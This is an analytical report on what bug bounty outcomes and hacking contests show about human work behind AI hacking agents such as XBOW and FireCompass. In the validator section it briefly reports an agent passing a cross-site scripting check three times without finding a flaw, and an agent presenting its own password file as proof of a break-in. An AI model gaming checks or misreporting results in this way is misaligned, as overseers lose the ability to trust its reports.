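# Bug Bounty Results and Hacking Contests as Evidence of What Humans Add to AI Hacking Agents

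## How bug bounties and hacking contests work, and what human contribution means

A bug bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid security vulnerabilities in its software. Many organisations run their programs through a platform such as HackerOne, which checks the reports and ranks the people who send them. Some accounts on these platforms now belong to the builders of offensive agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out hacking steps with tools, as authorised by a program's rules. HackerOne calls them "hackbots". An agent's operator is the person or company that builds it, runs it and is responsible for it. Offensive agents also enter hacking contests, sometimes against human teams.

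People work with most of these agents, choosing targets, reading results and deciding what to submit. Bug bounty records and contest scores are therefore among the few public sources of data on humans and agents hacking together, and they provide some evidence of how much of the success comes from the humans. Nobody collected them for that purpose, so interpreting them requires knowing what each number counts.

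### One report, from scope to final state

A bug bounty program's policy sets its scope, meaning the websites, apps or source code that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw the organisation wants to hear about. Paid programs usually also list how much they pay. In its public program, the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) pays $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one. GitHub also lists ineligible findings, such as missing security headers with no demonstrated way to attack, and closes reports about them as Not Applicable.

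The agent tests the shop and produces a candidate finding, which is a claim that a vulnerability exists. Language models produce many plausible but false claims, as HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins noted in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. Some operators therefore add a validator, an automatic check that is often ordinary code. If the agent reports that an attacker can run a script in a customer's browser, the validator can load the page and check whether the script runs. The operator's staff may then read the finding before submitting it, a step known as pre-submission review.

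HackerOne now requires proof of identity before anyone submits to a paid program, and a program can also require a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for a researcher's track record. The software project Node.js set its minimum at 1.0 after a flood of low-quality reports (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since February 2026, newcomers with no Signal have been unable to submit to Node.js through HackerOne and have to contact its security team another way.

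The next step is triage, in which the receiving side checks the report. On programs that buy HackerOne's triage service, an AI system looks at each new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*. The system forwards the report to a validation team, queues it for a human intake analyst or, when its confidence is high enough, closes the report or asks for more information by itself. An analyst who confirms the flaw writes a summary with steps to reproduce it, suggests a severity and an award, and passes the report to the organisation. The organisation's engineers may then test the flaw again, as those at the software company GitLab do under the "trust but verify" rule in GitLab's *HackerOne Process*.

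A person does not always make the final decision on a report. According to a November 2026 update in *Navigating the AI Wave*, by HackerOne's head of operations, Tony Lee (2026), agents process close to 50% of report volume. They handle the clear-cut cases, which are spam, duplicates and other reports that need no fix. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it.

HackerOne's *Report States* gives the meaning of each state, and HackerOne's *Reputation* the points that the submitter gains or loses:

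| State | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged (still open) | Someone has confirmed the flaw; the organisation has yet to fix it | +7, withdrawn if the report closes as anything but Resolved |
| Resolved | The organisation has fixed the flaw | the same +7, now permanent unless the bug reopens |
| Duplicate | The organisation already knew, or one fix settles several reports | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report and the timing |
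| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 |
| Not Applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible issue | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability | −10 |

Operators who publish results usually give an outcome count, which lists how many of their reports ended in each state and how many are still pending. A Duplicate may be a correct finding that someone else reported first, which reflects speed rather than accuracy, or it may repeat a Not Applicable report and be wrong. Informative covers accepted risks, known issues, and reports whose senders did not answer a request for more information within 30 days. In rare cases, the organisation later changes a Triaged report to Duplicate or Informative. The same count can give quite different success rates, depending on whether duplicates count as successes and whether pending reports are left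 out.

### Paid programs and disclosure programs

A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) accepts reports but does not pay for them. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* compares it to a "see something, say something" notice for the internet. The program's policy states what outsiders may test, how to report a flaw, and that the organisation will not take legal action against them. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, required federal agencies to publish such policies, open them to the general public, and accept anonymous reports. CISA kept bug bounties separate and optional, on the grounds that money attracts people who might not otherwise look but may also bring more low-quality submissions.

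Vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) often have a wider scope than paid programs and draw less attention because they do not pay, according to HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP*. An agent that works through many VDPs therefore has fewer competitors and probably encounters more flaws that nobody has looked for. In a paid program, more people have searched the same systems, and the organisation pays for the reports it accepts. A hundred resolved reports from VDPs are not equivalent to a hundred from paid programs, even when an outcome count adds them together.

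### Reputation, Signal and Impact

Every HackerOne account starts with a reputation of 100. The table above gives the points for report states. A bounty adds another 50 points if it is at least one standard deviation above the program's mean bounty, 25 if it is above the mean by less than that, 15 if it is at the mean or up to one standard deviation below it, and 10 if it is lower. Each of a program's first ten bounties adds 10 points until HackerOne recalculates. Reports to VDPs that HackerOne labels "Essential" earn no reputation.

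These rules reward volume. Suppose one account reports 40 routine flaws with bounties in the lowest band, and another reports 10 flaws with bounties in the highest. The first gains 40 × (7 + 10) = 680 points and the second 10 × (7 + 50) = 570, so the account with the routine flaws ranks higher. Difficulty counts to some extent, because a top bounty earns as many points as several small ones. But the bonus depends on the size of the bounty, which mostly reflects severity, and a critical flaw can be easy to find. The bonus is also relative to each program, so the best bounty at a company that pays little earns as many points as the best at one that pays a lot.

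An account can gain reputation on HackerOne even when most of its reports are invalid. If its reports are all either valid or Not Applicable and it earns no bounties, it gains reputation on average when more than 5 in 12 (about 42%) are valid. If every valid report also earns the smallest bounty bonus, the threshold falls to 5 in 22 (about 23%). Informative reports don't affect reputation. An operator with an agent can therefore submit many more reports that may fail than a person working alone could with the same effort. However, HackerOne limits the number of reports from accounts whose reputation drops, and programs can set a minimum Signal.

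HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact as the average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50. Signal requires more than three closed reports, and Impact more than three bounties. The two accounts above both have a perfect Signal of 7, but their Impact scores are 10 and 50, which reverses their ranking. In HackerOne's example, Alice and Bob both have 141 reputation points, but Alice has a Signal of 4.6 and an Impact of 15.83, while Bob has 2.09 and 9.5.

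Signal's formula leaves out duplicates and informative reports, which matters for agents. An account with 10 resolved reports, 30 duplicates and 40 informative ones has a Signal of 7, the same as an account with only the 10 resolved reports, although the programs read 80 reports to get 10 fixes.

What a rank means therefore depends on the leaderboard. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* include one for total reputation, one that counts only high and critical findings, and others by country, by type of asset, and for VDPs and paid programs separately. When the company XBOW took its offensive agent to the top of the US leaderboard in 2025, Prins said the ranking was "measured by reputation". HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies reputation by the account's percentile for Signal and for Impact, which makes volume alone less useful. A high place on it also improves the chance of an invitation to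 private programs, so early success changes which targets an account can reach. Other platforms weigh severity more directly. HackenProof's *Points Guide*, for example, awards 10 points for a resolved low-severity report and 100 for a critical one.

### Contests and cyber reasoning systems

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams prove that they have solved a task by submitting a secret string, called a flag. The organisers build vulnerable programs or websites, or set puzzles in fields such as cryptography, and hide a flag in each. Teams score points for each flag, often more for tasks that few others solve. In another format, teams defend their own servers while attacking everyone else's. A flag is either right or wrong, so there is no need for triage or arguments about validity and severity. Unlike someone testing a real shop, however, the players know that every task has a solution.

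A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds, and often repairs, software vulnerabilities without human help during a run. A typical CRS searches software with several methods, including fuzzing, which feeds the software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. It then produces an input that triggers the flaw, writes a patch and tests that the software still works. In contests for these systems, people do all their work in the months before the start.

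### People alone, agent alone, team

When people work with an agent, the human contribution is the team's result minus what the agent achieves alone. Uplift is the team's result minus what the people achieve alone.

Suppose people alone find 5 of a test system's 40 known vulnerabilities, the agent alone finds 30, and the team finds 31. Human contribution is 31 − 30 = 1 and uplift is 31 − 5 = 26, so the agent helps the people a lot, but they add almost nothing to it. If the people alone found 30 and the agent alone found 5, a team total of 31 would give a human contribution of 26 and an uplift of 1. The team's total isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and it is the only number available for most bug bounty results.

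The word "uplift" comes from research on AI risk and on human performance. It most commonly means a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Many researchers express it as a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the probability without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) divide the team's performance by that of the people alone, which gives 31/5 = 6.2 in the first case above. They also propose a ratio for synergy, which divides the team's performance by that of the better lone performer and gives 31/30, or 1.03. Ratios allow comparison between tasks with different units, but they become infinite when the people alone achieve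 nothing, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag for a new capability. Differences stay finite and keep the original unit, here vulnerabilities found.

Their recommended experiment has all three conditions. Calculating human contribution requires the AI-alone condition, which also reveals when a person merely passes on the model's output.

Both differences depend on what one counts. If the agent alone would send 30 true reports and 60 false ones, and a reviewer deletes the 60, the number of valid findings does not change, so human contribution by that measure is zero. But the share of valid reports rises from a third to 100%, which helps the people who do the triage a great deal. Human contribution can also be negative if the reviewer deletes true reports too.

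### Five places where people act

A single number for human contribution does not show where the people did their work. There are five places where they can act:

1. Building the system: engineers choose the model, write its instructions and tools, and design the validators.
2. Choosing targets: someone decides which programs, websites or code the agent will test, and when it should move on.
3. Steering a run: a person gives hints, supplies a login, or stops the agent when it is stuck or about to do damage.
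4. Checking findings: staff reproduce a candidate finding and decide whether it is real and worth a report.
5. Writing and defending reports: someone explains the impact, answers the triage team's questions and disputes a closure or a severity rating.

"Agent alone" usually means that no human helps during the run or after it. Under this definition, the builders' work counts as part of the agent, and in a contest the organisers choose the targets for everybody. Every agent has human work behind it, so a claim of full autonomy has to be checked against this list.

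When HackerOne set rules for hackbots in February 2025, it made one of the five compulsory. According to Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots*, the rules forbade hackbots to run fully autonomously and required human experts to investigate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submission. They also made the operator responsible for whatever the agent did. Reports that followed these rules were therefore the work of humans and agents together. Compliance doesn't show how much the reviewers changed, though, because a reviewer could reject no findings or nine in ten and still satisfy the rule.

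### What the records leave out

In an experiment, a researcher would draw targets at random and give some to people, some to the agent and some to teams. In bug bounties, operators and researchers choose their own targets, tools and hours, and mostly decide what to publish. However, HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) bar companies from publicising their part in a program without the customer's written approval. This evidence is observational, so it is open to selection bias, because the cases that become visible differ from the rest, and to reporting bias, because some results stay private. Each kind of record also tends to lack results for at least one of the three groups.

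| Kind of record | What it usually shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's bug bounty results | The team | The agent alone, and people alone on the same targets |
| Platform-wide data | People and teams mixed together | The agent alone, and a clean line between people and teams |
| A contest with no human at the controls | The agent alone | People alone and the team |
| A contest that agents enter against people | The agent, sometimes with some help, and human teams | Mixed teams as a separate group |
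| A study with the same targets for people and agents | People alone and the agent alone | Often the team |

Human and AI work are hard to tell apart in platform data. In August 2025, HackerOne began to list individual researchers separately from "AI-powered collectives" on its leaderboard, as its *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced, and it now labels company accounts as businesses. But it has no special registration for AI agents, according to its *Researcher Business Accounts*, and an individual who runs one at home still appears as an individual. There is also no obvious earlier period to use as a human-only baseline. Lee describes January 2026 as the "human-only submission era" and dates AI-driven volume from February. But in HackerOne's survey of more than 2,000 researchers for 2024, which Prins reported a year earlier, 20% already called AI an essential part of their work.

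## XBOW on HackerOne: an autonomous agent with human review

The best-known offensive agent on HackerOne is XBOW, which tests websites for vulnerabilities and shares its name with the start-up that built it. Oege de Moor founded the company after leading GitHub's software research division. In June 2025 the agent reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking, and the company published a count of outcomes for the roughly 1,060 reports the agent had produced. The company's security staff reviewed these reports before submission, so the record reflects both the agent's work and theirs. The company and its critics disagree about how much the staff contributed.

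### The rankings

XBOW began trying its agent on bug bounties in 2024, while still developing it. Prins said in a February 2025 statement that the company had sent 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical, and had reached 11th place in the US, a ranking on HackerOne's US country board. HackerOne says its country boards rank researchers by the reputation they gain in a chosen period and include only people who have selected a country in their profile.

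On 24 June 2025, XBOW announced in *The Road to Top 1* that it had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to Jacobs (2025), in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard*, the agent's reputation was nearly 25% higher than that of its closest human competitor. FireCompass (2026), a rival company with its own agent, explained that HackerOne resets its leaderboards every quarter. Established researchers often start a quarter with older reports still awaiting a decision, and these add reputation when programs accept them. XBOW had no such backlog, so the company was surprised to reach first place.

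On 18 August, XBOW's head of security, Nico Waisman (2025), claimed in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had placed first worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. He did not name the leaderboard, but the description fits Highest Reputation, HackerOne's general ranking. Prins had publicly confirmed the US result, while the worldwide one is XBOW's own claim.

In the same post, Waisman said XBOW would stop competing for leaderboard rank. The company had wanted to know whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and he considered the question answered. XBOW would now focus on testing customers' software before release, though it would still use HackerOne to try out experimental features. First place doesn't fully establish that an autonomous hacker can match a human, because it shows only that one account gained more reputation points than any other that quarter, and that account had the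 support of a company's staff and computing budget.

### Where people acted in the pipeline

De Moor described the human role as small. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, he called the agent "a completely autonomous system" that needs a web address to start from and perhaps a login. People acted mainly at the start, to guide and prompt it, and at the end, to validate what it found. XBOW's own descriptions include more human work:

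| Stage | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Solved practice challenges and test scenarios | Wrote the tools, instructions and validators, and improved them after each round of results |
| Reading program rules | Extracted the scope from each policy | Corrected and completed the list by hand |
| Choosing targets | Scored websites and grouped near-identical ones | Decided which features counted towards the score |
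| Discovery | Searched for flaws and tried to exploit them | Supplied some starting information |
| Validation | Tested each candidate finding | Wrote the tests and repaired them when they failed |
| Pre-submission review | Nothing | Reviewed the findings before submission |
| After submission | Nothing | Closed some of their own reports as Not Applicable |

XBOW estimated that HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a start-up had the resources to test, so its engineers built a scoring system to choose among them. The system considered, among other things, whether a site had login forms, how many pages the agent could reach and whether a firewall protected it. Large companies often run many copies of one site, and a flaw in one copy probably exists in the others, so the software also compared sites by their text and screenshots to help the agent avoid testing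 duplicates.

Program policies were harder to process because companies write them for human readers. XBOW used language models and some manual curation to process them, but still made mistakes. One program removed XBOW because the program did not allow automatic scanners.

People decided what a promising target looks like, so the selection was partly human work, even though software did the scoring, which is easy to count as part of the agent. The same agent would presumably have found less on randomly chosen targets, but XBOW has not published results for such a test, so it is unclear how much the selection helped.

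XBOW's engineers also changed the agent during the campaign. Waisman wrote that XBOW tried each new capability on HackerOne and used the feedback to reduce false positives. De Moor told CyberScoop that when a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers took it as a sign that the model needed adjusting. The 1,060 reports therefore came from a series of versions, and very little of the human work between versions would have been visible in a single run.

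### Validators and the problem of rare flaws

Validators did much of the checking that a human reviewer would otherwise have had to do. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk for XBOW at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explained why they are necessary. Vulnerabilities are rare compared with the number of places an agent can look, so even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

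His example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 have it, and 99 of them test positive. The test also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. So 10,098 people test positive, and about 1% of them have the disease.

Suppose an agent examines a million places on various websites, and 100 of them contain a flaw. A language model that judged each place with 99% accuracy would produce 10,098 candidate findings, 99 of them real. For nine in ten findings to be real, the model could wrongly flag only 11 of the 999,900 places without a flaw, or about 1 in 91,000.

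Dolan-Gavitt reported that asking a language model whether a vulnerability was real gave very high false-positive rates. Letting the model run commands did not solve the problem. In one case, an agent made a mistake with quotation marks, read the password file on its own machine and presented it as proof of a break-in.

XBOW requires its agent to supply evidence that ordinary code can test. If the agent claims an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a website's database, it has to provide two requests, one that makes the database wait one second and one that makes it wait five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser, the validator loads the page in its own browser. According to XBOW's June post, a language model does the checking in some cases.

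The most reliable way to validate a finding is a canary, a long random string placed where no attacker should be able to reach it. If the agent returns the string, the flaw is real, because nobody could guess it. Planting a canary usually requires control over the target, which an outsider on HackerOne doesn't have, so for bug bounties XBOW had to use validators that work from outside. Its validators for cross-site scripting and redirects to an attacker's site are fairly reliable. Those for SQL injection, file reading and making a server send requests on an attacker's behalf are heuristics with somewhat more false positives.

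Some kinds of flaw have no good validator at all. Dolan-Gavitt named two:

- Business-logic flaws, in which every part of the software works as its programmers wrote it but the whole allows something the company never intended.
- Insecure direct object references, in which a user changes an identifier, such as an order number, and sees someone else's data.

Code cannot easily test for these because the test depends on what the company wants each user to be able to do. For the same reason, even a canary check can give a false positive. Many web apps for home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file on the device, so an agent that reads a hidden file there is only using an intended feature.

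People can supply the missing knowledge. XBOW's staff planted canaries by hand in parts of Redmine, a project management program, that they knew should be private. The staff had to decide what would count as a flaw, but the agent found a way around Redmine's access controls without being told about the flaw.

Validators also needed repairs. Dolan-Gavitt described three occasions on which the agent satisfied the cross-site scripting validator without finding a flaw. In one, the engineers had forgotten to check the type of address the agent submitted, and it submitted an address that was itself a script. In each case, a person worked out what had happened and could then fix the validator.

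Where validators work well, a reviewer at the end has little left to remove, and people contribute mostly by building the validators. For business-logic flaws, a person would still have to judge each candidate finding. XBOW's HackerOne reports come mostly from vulnerability classes that validators can test, so they provide little evidence of how much people would add in other classes.

### What became of the reports

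XBOW's June post gives the state of its reports as of that date:

| State | Reports | Share of 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Pending review by the program | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not Applicable | 36 | 3% |

These add up to 1,044, although XBOW gives the total as "nearly 1,060". Programs had accepted 433 reports (41%), by resolving or triaging them, and another 158 were still open. If programs accepted all the open reports, the share would rise to 57%. Among the 886 reports already decided, the accepted share was 49%, or 72% if duplicates are counted as correct findings.

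These percentages all describe the same reports, and the right one depends on the purpose. Programs had fixed 12% by June 2025. XBOW explained that most of the triaged reports came from VDPs that had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. For a company that wants to know how many false alarms such an agent would send, the more useful figure is the 28% of decided reports that programs closed as Informative or Not Applicable.

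The same post also claims that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue that they could act on. XBOW's own numbers contradict this. Programs or XBOW's staff had closed 245 reports as Informative or Not Applicable, and 158 had no decision yet, so at least 403 of the 1,044 had no such confirmation. XBOW attributed many of the Informative reports to programs that exclude flaws in third-party software or whole classes such as cache poisoning, in which an attacker makes a site store and serve a bad copy of a page. The flaws in those reports may have been real.

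The severity figures have a similar problem. XBOW wrote that over the previous 90 days program owners had classified its vulnerabilities as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. That makes 885, but only 799 reports in XBOW's whole record were not closed as Informative or Not Applicable. Even if all of the 16 or so uncounted reports were valid, at least 70 of the labels belong to reports closed in one of those two ways. The labels probably include severities that XBOW proposed itself, since HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* tells researchers to assign a severity when they submit. They are therefore weak evidence of what programs thought.

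The volume of reports grew quickly. XBOW sent 65 in its first few months, then about ten a day if it sent those 885 reports within the 90 days. The share it described as critical fell from 31% (20 of the first 65) to 6% (54 of the 885). Perhaps staff gave each target more attention in the early months, or perhaps the agent found more medium flaws once it covered more sites.

The report outcomes also suggest, indirectly, that the human review was fairly light, at least on scope. All 36 Not Applicable reports and all 209 informative ones had passed both a validator and XBOW's security team. XBOW's staff later closed most of the 36 themselves, so they sometimes changed their minds after submission. If many of the informative reports broke a program's written exclusions, a reviewer who compared each finding with the policy could have held them back. The outcomes don't show how many candidate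 findings the reviewers rejected.

### The hacker-in-the-loop rule

XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's reports because HackerOne's February 2025 rules required a human to confirm every finding, an arrangement HackerOne calls "hacker-in-the-loop". HackerOne's records therefore contain no results for XBOW's agent alone.

XBOW regards the review as a formality. Albert Ziegler (2026), XBOW's head of AI, wrote in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* that people reviewed the findings for compliance and took no part in discovery or exploitation. He also wrote that there was "no human in the loop" for any of XBOW's results, which is accurate only if the loop excludes the human review that followed the agent's exploit.

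If XBOW's staff only deleted findings, the agent alone would have produced at least the same 433 accepted reports, and the review improved accuracy without adding valid findings. This doesn't account for people's work on targets and validators, or any help they gave in explaining a flaw's impact.

The accuracy might still have affected the ranking. De Moor told CyberScoop that the agent's false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. If 10% of the findings that reached the reviewers were false, they removed about 118 to arrive at 1,060. If XBOW had submitted those 118 and they had been closed as Not Applicable, it would have lost 590 reputation points, compared with the roughly 3,030 that 433 accepted reports earn before bounty bonuses. That loss would have erased most of a 25% lead. If only 1% were false, the reviewers removed about 11, and submitting them would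 hardly have changed the ranking. XBOW has not published how many findings the reviewers removed.

The rule was still in HackerOne's code of conduct in late November 2026. The wording was almost the same as in 2025, but without the word "yet" after the statement that hackbots must not operate fully autonomously. HackerOne had also added general duties for anyone who uses AI. Researchers must check all AI-generated output and remain accountable for it, "regardless of whether a human or a tool generated the first draft", as Lee put it. Sending large numbers of low-quality or unverified reports brings a final warning for a first offence, a 12-month ban for a second and a permanent ban for a third.

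### The Docker Hub campaign

XBOW also ran its agent on software outside any bug bounty platform. The software came from Docker Hub, a public library of packages, called images, that anyone can download and run. Because XBOW ran the images on its own machines, it needed no program's permission to attack them and could plant canaries automatically.

According to Dolan-Gavitt, the company collected a list of about 25 million repositories and ranked them by how likely they were to be realistic web applications. The ranking used download counts, stars, age, size and a language model's opinion on whether the project was mature and the attacks made sense for it. The agent then attacked each selected image 100 times for each of four groups of flaws. It had the source code, which Dolan-Gavitt said improves results. People prepared the targets to avoid meaningless successes. They had to change default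 passwords, for example, because many of the agent's "solves" otherwise consisted of logging in as the administrator.

By August 2025, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from this campaign, and 22 of them had received a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known flaws. About 650 more were waiting to be reported. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding each project's maintainers and sending them reports. Reports could also go unanswered. The agent found a way to read files through a demonstration app for MapProxy, a program that serves maps, and the maintainers had not replied after 90 days.

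About 79% of the issues had therefore not reached anyone who could fix them. People contributed little to finding these flaws once the system was running, but they determined how quickly the findings became reports. HackerOne removes most of the work of reporting, because each program has a submission form and someone whose job is to read what arrives. That may be one reason XBOW could send more than five times as many reports there.

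The 650 have weaker support than the 174 because no maintainer had looked at them. Canaries make it unlikely that the agent invented the flaws, but some may be intended behaviour. Waisman noted that open-source web applications tend to be smaller and less complex than large production systems, which is why XBOW moved on to HackerOne.

### The sceptics' case and XBOW's answers

Sceptics accept that the agent found real flaws, but they argue that the flaws were easy, that much of the competition was weak, and that nobody outside XBOW knows how much of the work its staff did.

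Casey Ellis, founder of HackerOne's competitor Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the vulnerabilities such agents find vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and confirm with a program. He described the agent as "autonomous within the scope you set for it". Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at XBOW's badges on HackerOne and saw "surface material" such as data leaks and cross-site scripting. Prins said that tools like this one excel in volume but not yet in business impact. He gave XBOW's score as about 17. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but it must be Impact, the average bounty bonus, because the scale goes up to 50. A score of 17 means that XBOW's typical bounty was close to the average for the program that paid it.

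De Moor rejected this description and promised examples of more complex findings. The 296 reports labeled high or critical support him, although the doubts about those labels apply here too. XBOW also reported a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' product for secure remote access, that affected more than 2,000 machines. Ziegler later described a 48-step attack that started from a low-severity flaw and ended with the agent reconstructing a file from the server, byte by byte, using the pixels of an image. This is good evidence that the agent can do difficult work without help, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it does.

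The LessWrong forum post *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026) makes the most detailed case against XBOW. Its author is a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field. Based on XBOW's HackerOne profile, the post puts its total bounties since February 2024 at less than $40,000. That averages less than $93 for each of the 433 accepted reports, though many went to programs that pay nothing. De Moor had already told CyberScoop that XBOW earned less from bounties than the agent cost to run.

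The author also cites a colleague who used HackerOne's category boards to estimate that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. This estimate is second-hand, and most of XBOW's reports are not public. In Dolan-Gavitt's published breakdown of the Docker Hub campaign, cross-site scripting made up 52% of the reported flaws. Both figures are consistent with the agent doing best where validators are strongest. Prins made a similar point about hackbots in general to HackerOne's blog, and added that individual researchers still found most of the high-impact, business-critical flaws.

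The LessWrong post suggests that, at best, a highly paid researcher checked whether each flaw was real and, at worst, staff picked the interesting findings out of a longer list. XBOW says the review was only for compliance. The many reports marked informative make heavy selection for interest less plausible, because a team that submitted only its best findings would probably have sent fewer of them. A log of how many findings the reviewers rejected and how many hours they spent would settle the matter.

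### After the race

HackerOne split its leaderboards into separate rankings for individuals and collectives in August 2025, after other researchers complained about competing with a company. Prins agreed that the comparison was unequal. He told CyberScoop that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it, but that its use of AI was nothing special because many hackers use it.

HackerOne's leaderboards now show individuals by default, according to its documentation, and visitors can switch to businesses, the label that replaced collectives, or to everyone. HackerOne's terms for commercial members, in effect since May 2026, require the business label for companies and for people who take part on a company's behalf. A consultancy whose staff never use AI tools therefore counts as a business, so the split cannot serve as a comparison between humans and AI.

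It also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. The LessWrong post observes that the same individual freelancers topped the leaderboards in 2026 as before, even though AI models had improved. But XBOW had stopped competing for rank, and HackerOne's default view leaves out companies. The post's other evidence, conversations with researchers who use AI and still do most of the work themselves, does not depend on the leaderboards.

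XBOW has remained active on HackerOne. In a snapshot from 17 July 2026, FireCompass ranked its own agent ahead of XBOW on the leaderboard for US businesses that test web applications, measured by reputation from high and critical flaws. Ziegler wrote in March 2026 that switching XBOW to OpenAI's GPT-5 more than doubled its performance on benchmarks and real targets, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 improved it further. But he did not publish a new outcome count, and he still put the number of HackerOne reports at "over 1,060", the same figure as in June 2025.

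Two months later, Ziegler wrote that a model is "a brain without a body" and works best with a skilled human in control, as quoted in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). He was writing about AI models, whereas XBOW sells the tools, coordination and validators it builds around them. His statement is compatible with "no human in the loop" if engineers have built human skill into that software, but then the phrase describes only the run and leaves out their work.

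## Other agents whose operators published report outcomes

XBOW has not published how many findings its staff rejected or what its campaign cost. In 2026, several smaller operators released results that fill some of these gaps. FireCompass ran its agent on HackerOne with a stated budget and published the outcomes of a full quarter's reports. Joseph Thacker and a partner, both independent researchers, disclosed how many of their agent's unfiltered findings were false. Two other companies, Shinobi and HACKBOX, announced first-place finishes but published few or no outcomes.

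### What a top-three place required

FireCompass's agent competed from April to July 2026. In FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), chief executive Bikash Barai described the result as a top-three place on "a global bug bounty leaderboard". The boards were narrower than that. In its longer account, FireCompass explained that these were the best ranks it reached with HackerOne's filters set to the US, businesses and web applications, as captured on 17 July:

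- Third on the US country board for April to June.
- Second for Highest Critical Reputation, ahead of XBOW, for the first 17 days of July. This board counts only reputation from high and critical reports.
- First among Up and Comers for the same 17 days. This board includes only accounts whose first valid report came within the past 90 days.

The company's investor EC-Council (2026), which certifies security professionals, used the more accurate phrase "top three U.S. business researchers", but it gave April to June as the period for all three ranks, although two come from July. On another page, FireCompass claimed second place for April to June and sixth place of all time, without naming the boards. HackerOne did not verify any of these claims.

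It is unclear how many companies FireCompass competed with, because HackerOne's documentation doesn't give the number of business accounts. The filtered board also leaves out any company that HackerOne hasn't labelled as a business. A company gets the label by contacting HackerOne, which checks its registration details before assigning it.

FireCompass placed third among US businesses with 19 accepted reports, which gives some idea of the competition. It sent 150 reports between April and June. The 19 accepted ones earned 7 reputation points each, or 133 in total, and it lost 30 points for six Not Applicable reports. Duplicates added at most 116, so its total before bounties was at most 219. At the same 7 points each, XBOW's 433 accepted reports were worth about 3,030 points, though they took longer to accumulate. Bounty bonuses could have raised FireCompass's total by up to 950, but the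 company did not publish its bounties.

The July ranks are even weaker evidence because the leaderboards had just reset. By 17 July, FireCompass had sent only 37 reports in the new quarter, 17 of them rated high or critical.

HACKBOX gave no such numbers for its claim. According to its press release *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026), its agent HACKBOX.AI took first place in HackerOne's "monthly overall rankings" for the fourth quarter of 2025, shortly after joining. HackerOne's list of leaderboards includes no board with that name, and a monthly ranking for a whole quarter is odd. The company did not disclose the number of reports, their outcomes, the cost, what its staff did, or whether the ranking included individual researchers. An agent could rank first by reporting hundreds of routine flaws or a few serious ones, with any amount of human work.

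Shinobi (2026), which makes an agent of the same name, published slightly more. It showed itself ranked first on HackerOne's business leaderboard on 10 August 2026, and reported that programs had accepted over 80% of its submissions and marked the rest as duplicates. It did not give the total number of submissions. Its breakdown by type of flaw adds up to 161, but that may include findings that staff never submitted.

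### One review shift a day

FireCompass's outcome count is the most complete of the four:

| State | Reports | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4.0% |
| Triaged | 13 | 8.7% |
| Duplicate | 58 | 38.7% |
| Informative | 49 | 32.7% |
| Not Applicable | 6 | 4.0% |
| Still under review | 18 | 12.0% |

The press release gives 204 reports for the whole run and the longer account gives 205. FireCompass sent 150 from April to June and 37 in July, so it presumably sent the other 18 or so before April.

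FireCompass presented the 4% Not Applicable rate as evidence of precision, but that rate leaves out the Informative reports, which also called for no action. Of the 132 reports with a decision, programs closed 55 (42%) as Informative or Not Applicable, compared with 28% for XBOW. All 55 had passed both automated validation and a human reviewer assigned to confirm that the flaw was exploitable and in scope. As with XBOW, this suggests that the reviewers either applied the scope rules loosely or often disagreed with programs about impact.

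The company also reported that 64% of its 101 "severity-rated" findings were critical or high. That is also the number of reports that were not Informative, so the ratings probably include duplicates, pending reports and Not Applicable ones, and they don't show how severe the 19 accepted flaws were.

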